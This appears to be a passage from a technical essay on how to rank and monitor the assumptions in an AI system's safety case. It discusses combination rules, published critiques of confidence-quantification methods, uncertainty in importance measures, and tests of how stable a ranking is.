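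If neither approach works, the team can give the evidence an expiry date. For example, a finding that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack could expire with every new version of the model, and after six months even without one, because users find new ways to get more out of the same model. The system would then need new tests to stay in service. An expiry date limits how long a failure can go undetected. If new tests couldn't reveal the failure either, the team can only restrict the system's use or tell whoever approves deployment that the case depends on something nobody can check.

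### Why some checks should go to low-ranked assumptions

If a team monitors only the top 20 of its 300 assumptions, it learns almost nothing about the rest. An assumption wrongly ranked 250th will stay there because nobody collects the readings that would show the mistake.

A few random checks can reveal failures among the assumptions the team doesn't monitor. Suppose 14 of the 280 unmonitored assumptions have already failed without anyone noticing. If the team picks 20 at random and examines them properly, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 14. If it examines a different 20 every quarter, the chance over a year is more than 99%. Finding one is a strong reason to look again at how the team made the list, although the other 13 would still need fixing.

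The team should select the assumptions to check at random, because people tend to pick the ones they already worry about, and those are probably on the list. The team can give a higher chance of selection to assumptions that nobody has examined since release, as long as every assumption has some chance.

Broad measures of the whole system, like the nuclear plants' count of unplanned shutdowns, can cover the low-ranked assumptions between checks. For an AI system, these might be counts of all incidents and near misses. If one of these events comes from an assumption that wasn't on the monitoring list, the team should add the assumption and find out at which stage it was left out. The stage matters because a wrong estimate at the fifth may affect only that assumption, while a missing tag at the fourth could have kept a whole group off the list.

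## How robust are the rankings?

Random checks reveal mistakes in a ranking only after the system is in use. A team can find some of them earlier by changing details that shouldn't matter much, such as how the argument is divided up, and seeing whether the order changes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* says that probably no current method gives a reliable absolute figure for confidence in a safety case, but that comparisons between parts of a case should still be useful. That may be right, but comparisons aren't automatically safer than absolute figures, because an order can reverse completely without anyone changing an estimate.

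### The choice of combination rule

Suppose a claim has three subclaims, with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. The table gives the criticality of each subclaim, in that order, under four ways of combining them.

| Rule | Sensitivity | Loss on failure |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication (the claim needs all three) | 0.68, 0.72, 0.765 | 0.612 each |
| Product of doubts (independent support) | 0.03, 0.02, 0.015 | 0.027, 0.017, 0.012 |
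| Sum of doubts (a safe lower limit) | 1 each, for small changes | 0.55 each |
| Average with equal weights | 0.333 each | 0.300, 0.283, 0.267 |

Under multiplication, the weakest subclaim has the highest sensitivity because the other two are the stronger ones. Under the product of doubts, the strongest subclaim comes first because the other two would give the least cover if it failed. Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, derive a matching result for components that back each other up. The risk achievement worth of each component is 1 divided by its own probability of failure, which gives 10, 6.7 and 5 here. (Their next sentence says that the least reliable component ranks highest, but the formula gives the opposite.)

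Loss on failure is steadier, because it either ties the three subclaims or puts them in the same order, with the strongest first. But how they compare with the rest of the argument still depends on the rule. The loss for the first subclaim is 0.612 under multiplication, almost 23 times the 0.027 under the product of doubts. An assumption elsewhere with a loss of 0.2 would rank below all three subclaims under multiplication and above them under the product of doubts.

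Every step in the cyberattack fragment is necessary, so multiplication is the right rule. It ranks detection first by sensitivity, followed by shutdown and then revision, whereas the product of doubts would reverse that order.

Testing and static analysis are a harder case because they might miss the same faults. If a team doesn't know how far two subclaims overlap, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying the alternative rules to see how much the result changes. An assumption that stays near the top under every plausible rule can go on the monitoring list straight away. If its rank depends on the rule, someone first has to find out how the subclaims are related.

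Different importance measures also give different orders. *Aggregation of importance measures for decision making in reliability engineering* combines several orders into one and tests the approach on a backup feed-water system in a nuclear plant. One of its procedures makes the combined order follow majority preferences among the original orders. Combining orders could help if several measures suited the same purpose. But a combined order that included gain on confirmation would rank assumptions that need work before release higher, so choosing one suitable measure seems better for a monitoring list.

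### How the argument is divided

Averaging makes the result depend on how finely someone divides the claims. Suppose an assessor has 95% confidence in one subclaim and 50% in another, for an average of 72.5%. If someone then splits the first subclaim into ten smaller ones, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%, although the system has not changed. The weak subclaim's weight drops from 1/2 to 1/11, and its failure would lower the average by only 4.5 percentage points instead of 25, so it could easily be left off a monitoring list.

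These figures come from Bloomfield and Rushby's simplified version of an objection by Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. One of the original examples uses a scale from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied). A system has ten hazards, and there is excellent evidence that nine are under control. The only evidence about the tenth is the responsible engineer's opinion that it probably isn't. The claim that the system is safe scores 1.85. If the analysts define the first nine hazards as a single hazard, the score falls to 1.25.

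Graydon and Holloway reviewed 12 methods. Five use Bayesian networks, six use Dempster–Shafer theory or something related, and one uses weighted averages. The reviewers tried to reproduce each method's published example and then changed it to see whether the result became implausible. They found counterexamples for nine methods. Two of the other three had no worked example that the reviewers could reproduce, and the third's example didn't suit this kind of test.

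In six of the methods, good evidence for some claims could hide missing or contrary evidence about others. For instance, the method of Ayoub and colleagues gives a sufficiency of 0.801 to an argument about 21 hazards with good evidence for each. That figure drops only to 0.765 if the evidence about one hazard is worthless, and only to 0.777 if operating history shows that one hazard is occurring far more often than the argument allows.

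Another network has separate nodes for how often a system fails and how severe the failures are. It gives the same safety rating to a system whose frequent failures are minor and to one whose frequent failures are disastrous, although their risks differ by a factor of at least 100,000. A team ranking assumptions could make the same mistake if it averaged likelihood and severity separately before combining them.

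### A hazard list that hardly matters

One counterexample directly affects rankings. Zhao and colleagues built a Bayesian network for the claim that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B. When Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in the top claim fell only from 89.996% to 86.404%. In this network, someone almost sure that the list was incomplete would still be 86% confident that the system was safe.

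The cause is a single table in the network, which gives the premises at least a 0.8 probability of being adequate even when the list is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues call these values "very arbitrary".

Bloomfield and Rushby would make completeness a sideclaim and multiply by the confidence in it. A formula that Hafver and colleagues write down, but advise against using, falls between the two approaches. It treats a conclusion as 50% likely when the reasoning behind it fails:

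confidence = subclaims × sideclaim + 0.5 × (1 − sideclaim)

The table compares all three, with 90% confidence that the engineers have eliminated the listed hazards and 85% confidence that the list is complete.

| Method | Confidence in the top claim | Loss if the list is incomplete (points) | Loss if a listed hazard remains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published network | 89.5% | 3.1 | 89.5 |
| Failed reasoning counts as 50% | 84.0% | 34.0 | 76.5 |
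| Multiplication by the sideclaim | 76.5% | 76.5 | 76.5 |

The assumption that the list is complete moves from almost irrelevant to joint first in the ranking. An assessor who looked only at confidence in the top claim would see a much smaller change, a fall from 89.5% to 76.5%.

### How good are the replies?

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that none of these counterexamples affects their current method. Their main reply is that a subclaim with very low confidence would fail the logical check, which comes first in Assurance 2.0, so a high average could never hide it.

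That is a good answer for a release decision, but it doesn't make the ranking reliable. A monitoring list covers assumptions that passed the check but may fail later, and the average still determines how much each one seems to matter. With 21 equally weighted hazards at about 80% confidence, losing control of one lowers the average by only about 4 points, although the same event would make the argument fail the logical check. Bloomfield and Rushby also give no cutoff for "very low". They calculate confidence for the cyberattack fragment with detection at 48%, a value that a strict assessor might have rejected at the first stage.

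They reply that an argument usually divides into claims naturally, and that confidence in the parts would adjust if the division changed. If someone split a test campaign into ten, each small campaign would justify less confidence than the whole. This is true of evidence, but the example splits a claim. If the whole claim is true, every part of it is true, so confidence in a part can't be lower than the 95% confidence in the whole. Confidence in each part would have to drop to about 75% to keep the average at 72.5%.

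A better reply uses their own formula for partitioned subclaims. If the first subclaim covers half the risk, each of its ten parts covers 5%. The total then stays at 72.5% without any change to the confidences, and the weak subclaim still accounts for a loss of 25 points. The fault therefore lies in the equal weights. Graydon and Holloway note that every published example that weighted an argument over hazards used equal weights, and that the papers gave no other guidance on choosing them.

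The reply about the hazard list is the most convincing, because a nearly worthless list should leave the argument with almost no support. Multiplying by the sideclaim gives 89.9% when confidence in the list is 99.9%, but only about 0.09% when it is 0.1%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%, so they print 0.009%.)

However, this works only if the author makes completeness a sideclaim rather than an ordinary subclaim. Suppose a step covers two equally weighted hazards, with 90% confidence that each is under control and 85% confidence that the list is complete. As a sideclaim, completeness has a loss on failure of 76.5 points, against 38.3 for each hazard. If the author instead draws it as a third subclaim and averages all three, it falls from first place to last, with a loss of 28.3 points against 30 for each hazard.

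Graydon and Holloway accept that a method with some implausible results could still be accurate in most cases, but say that only experiments or historical studies could show this. Their review also concerns release decisions, and a method could give the wrong level of confidence but still rank assumptions correctly. However, the hazard list shows that the order can be wrong too.

### Uncertain estimates

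Suppose a team estimates the expected harm from one assumption's failure at $2 million a year and from another's at $1.5 million, but knows each likelihood only to within a factor of three. The true figure could be from about $0.7 million to $6 million for the first assumption and from $0.5 million to $4.5 million for the second. If each figure is uniformly distributed over its range on a logarithmic scale and the two errors are independent, there is about a 62% chance that the first assumption has the higher expected harm. The order would be certain only if the estimates differed by at least a factor of nine.

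Errors in the same direction distort the ranking less. If one optimistic expert underestimated both likelihoods by the same factor, the order would still be right.

Analysts of nuclear and space systems have studied this problem for decades. In 1975, Howard Lambert suggested drawing failure rates at random to see how much an importance ranking varies. The first systematic method came about 20 years later, according to *Epistemic Uncertainty in the Ranking and Categorization of Probabilistic Safety Assessment Model Elements* (Borgonovo, 2008). In its guidance, the US nuclear regulator tells plant operators to make sure that uncertain data don't affect how they categorise equipment.

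Borgonovo shows that uncertain data make the categories uncertain. An analyst draws thousands of possible sets of inputs, recalculates the importance measures for each set, and counts how often each item exceeds the threshold. For example, a pump might fall in the "high importance" category in 70% of the trials. The same trials give the probability that one item is more important than another. The paper applies this approach to a model of a major coolant leak at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho.

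Borgonovo and Smith calculated 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges for the risk achievement worth of events in a model of NASA lunar missions. The ranges overlapped so much that a decision maker couldn't be certain which events were important. So even a detailed engineering model with failure data may not support an exact ranking, and a safety case that depends on subjective confidence values is unlikely to do better.

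Using a single best estimate for each input can also produce the wrong order when several components share the same unknown failure rate. Suppose a system has two pairs of backup pumps. Each pump in the first pair has a 12% chance of failing. Both pumps in the second pair have the same chance of failing, which is equally likely to be 1% or 19% and so averages 10%. Based on the averages, losing a pump from the first pair looks worse, because the remaining pump is more likely to fail.

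But if a pump from the second pair fails, the 19% rate becomes much more likely, and the chance that its partner fails rises to 18.1%. Losing a pump from the second pair is therefore more serious. Borgonovo and Smith propose a version of risk achievement worth that accounts for this by averaging the risk over all possible inputs, both before and after the failure. Baraldi, Zio and Compare (2008), in *Importance measures in presence of uncertainties*, propose a criterion for ranking risk contributors whose inputs are probability distributions.

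The same thing could happen in a safety case if two assumptions rely on one expert's estimate of how often staff ignore alarms. If one assumption fails, the team should also reconsider the other.

### Assumptions missing from the list

Changing the estimates can't reveal an assumption that isn't in the calculation. In Assurance 2.0, a team can record this kind of doubt in a sideclaim that the list of subclaims is complete, or as a residual doubt if they can't tie the concern to any particular part of the argument. An assessor can give either a confidence below 1, which keeps the total confidence from being too high. Either may also rank high, but the team still won't know which unknown assumption to watch.

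A missing assumption can also distort the ranks of the assumptions on the list. In the shutdown example, adding the supplier's software doubled the loss on failure for the developer's own monitoring. A stable ranking can therefore still be wrong if everyone who tested it left out the same assumption.

Two teams working separately can estimate how many assumptions they have both missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team lists 240 assumptions and the other 200, with 160 on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's assumptions, so it probably found about two thirds of all the assumptions, which suggests a total of 300. Together the teams listed 280, so about 20 are missing. The true number is probably higher, because assumptions that are hard for one team to see are likely to be hard for the other too.

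### Testing a ranking

The simplest test is to vary the estimates at random and count how often each item stays near the top. The table shows the results for the five indicators proposed earlier for the cyberattack fragment, ranked by the harm they would avoid. Each chance of failure varies from a third of its estimate to three times its estimate, again on a logarithmic scale. The other numbers stay fixed, and the two detection indicators share the same chance of failure.

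| Indicator | Estimated harm avoided per year | Ranks first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps in the staff rota | $3.6 million | 51% | 99% |
| Surprise shutdown drills | $2.5 million | 26% | 94% |
| Reports from victims | $2.4 million | 24% | 100% |
| Hours from attack to alert | $0.6 million | 0% | 7% |
| Yearly audit of records | $0.16 million | 0% | 0% |

(The "ranks first" column adds up to 101% because of rounding.)

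The top place is uncertain, but the same three indicators rank highest in about 93% of trials. A team with money for three indicators could choose these with some confidence, but with money for only one it would have to look more closely at the estimates. Victims' reports are always in the top three because the only indicator that comes close to displacing them depends on the same chance of failure and gives a timely warning less often.

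Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are. It is the number of pairs of items in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

Tau gives every pair the same weight, which can mislead a team that uses the ranking to make a monitoring list. The 25 groups of assumptions from the staged procedure form 300 pairs. If the most critical group drops to 11th place, only 10 pairs change order and tau is still 0.93, but a team that monitors the top ten no longer monitors that group. If the bottom ten groups reverse their order, 45 pairs change and tau falls to 0.70, although the monitoring list stays the same. A team should therefore also count how many groups are in the top ten of both rankings.

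Borgonovo and Smith compare rankings using Savage scores, which give much more weight to changes near the top. The score for a place is the sum of 1/k over every place k from that one to the last. With 25 groups, the first two places score 3.82 and 2.82, while the last two score 0.08 and 0.04.

An average over many tests can hide the worst results. *CAPE* (2026) describes a system for ranking software vulnerabilities and tests it on 30 cases. The test raises or lowers the weight of one type of evidence at a time by half, then uses tau to compare the new order with the old one. The median tau was at least 0.93 for every type of evidence. But halving the weight on how easily attackers could exploit a vulnerability, or on how central the affected component was, pushed tau below 0.90 in more than a third of cases. The lowest values were 0.83 and 0.76. A team ranking the assumptions of a safety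 case can use the same test to find which weights need the most care.

Random variation leaves the combination rules and the diagram unchanged, so the team has to vary those separately. It could replace multiplication with the product of doubts wherever the relationship between subclaims is unclear, split or merge some claims, and turn a few sideclaims into subclaims. Graydon and Holloway suggest a more demanding test, in which several people each write an argument for the same system. If their arguments are all acceptable but give very different results, the method may be too sensitive to trust.

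Comparing independent assessors' scores is another check. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. Over 30 scores, they agreed exactly 60% of the time and were within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. They disagreed most when documents described a practice but there was no evidence that anyone enforced it. A one-level difference can matter more in a ranking than in the paper's own calculations, where it is reasonable to treat it as minor. If 300 assumptions were spread evenly over four levels, moving one of them up a level could carry it past about 75 others.

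The same person can also judge the same argument differently on different occasions. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students assessed short arguments and later repeated some of their assessments. Their first and second answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories on a verbal scale. Experienced assessors might be more consistent, but a team should ask each assessor to repeat a few judgements before treating small differences in rank as meaningful.

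Assessors also need to rank the assumptions without seeing the developer's opinion. Barrett and colleagues found that the Google DeepMind safety case they reviewed had no analysis of how critical its claims were. They recommend that developers say which parts they consider weakest, and that reviewers ideally decide for themselves before reading the developer's answer. The same approach would suit a monitoring list, because agreement between assessors means little if one has already seen the other's ranking.

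The order can also change after release as readings arrive. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses safety performance indicators to update confidence while a system is in operation. Good readings can make a backup look less critical, even though the backup is no more reliable than before. In the original shutdown example, the reports from other companies have a loss on failure of 0.133. If a year of good readings raises confidence in the developer's own monitoring from 0.8 to 0.99, that loss drops to 0.007.

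A team that recalculates its list automatically might then stop checking the backup. The team should therefore also rank the assumptions as if each member of a backup pair had failed, and keep checking any that would move to the top.

### Comparing rankings with later failures

A ranking could pass all these tests and still be wrong. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. They found only two empirical assessments of the 12 methods, the student experiment and a survey of 21 safety experts. Neither compared the results with what later happened to real systems. The stability tests above don't do this either, because they compare one calculated order with another.

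Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether systems with higher assessed confidence have fewer accidents, but this is difficult because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. Assumptions probably fail much more often than accidents happen, so a study of failed assumptions could produce results sooner.

Researchers could record a team's ranking at release, keep it unchanged, and later check which assumptions failed. Suppose the team monitors the top 20 of 300 assumptions, and 14 of the 300 fail within two years. If the ranking is unrelated to which assumptions fail, about one of the 14 should be in the top 20, and the chance of four or more being there is about 1%.

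Counting only the failures that the team noticed would bias the comparison, because a team notices more failures among the assumptions it monitors. The researchers would need to examine all 300, or a random sample from each group.

The researchers would also need to test likelihood and consequences separately, because an assumption can deserve to rank first for loss on failure and still never fail. When an assumption does fail, they could ask reviewers who haven't seen the ranking how much of the safety argument still stands, and compare the answers with the loss the team predicted.
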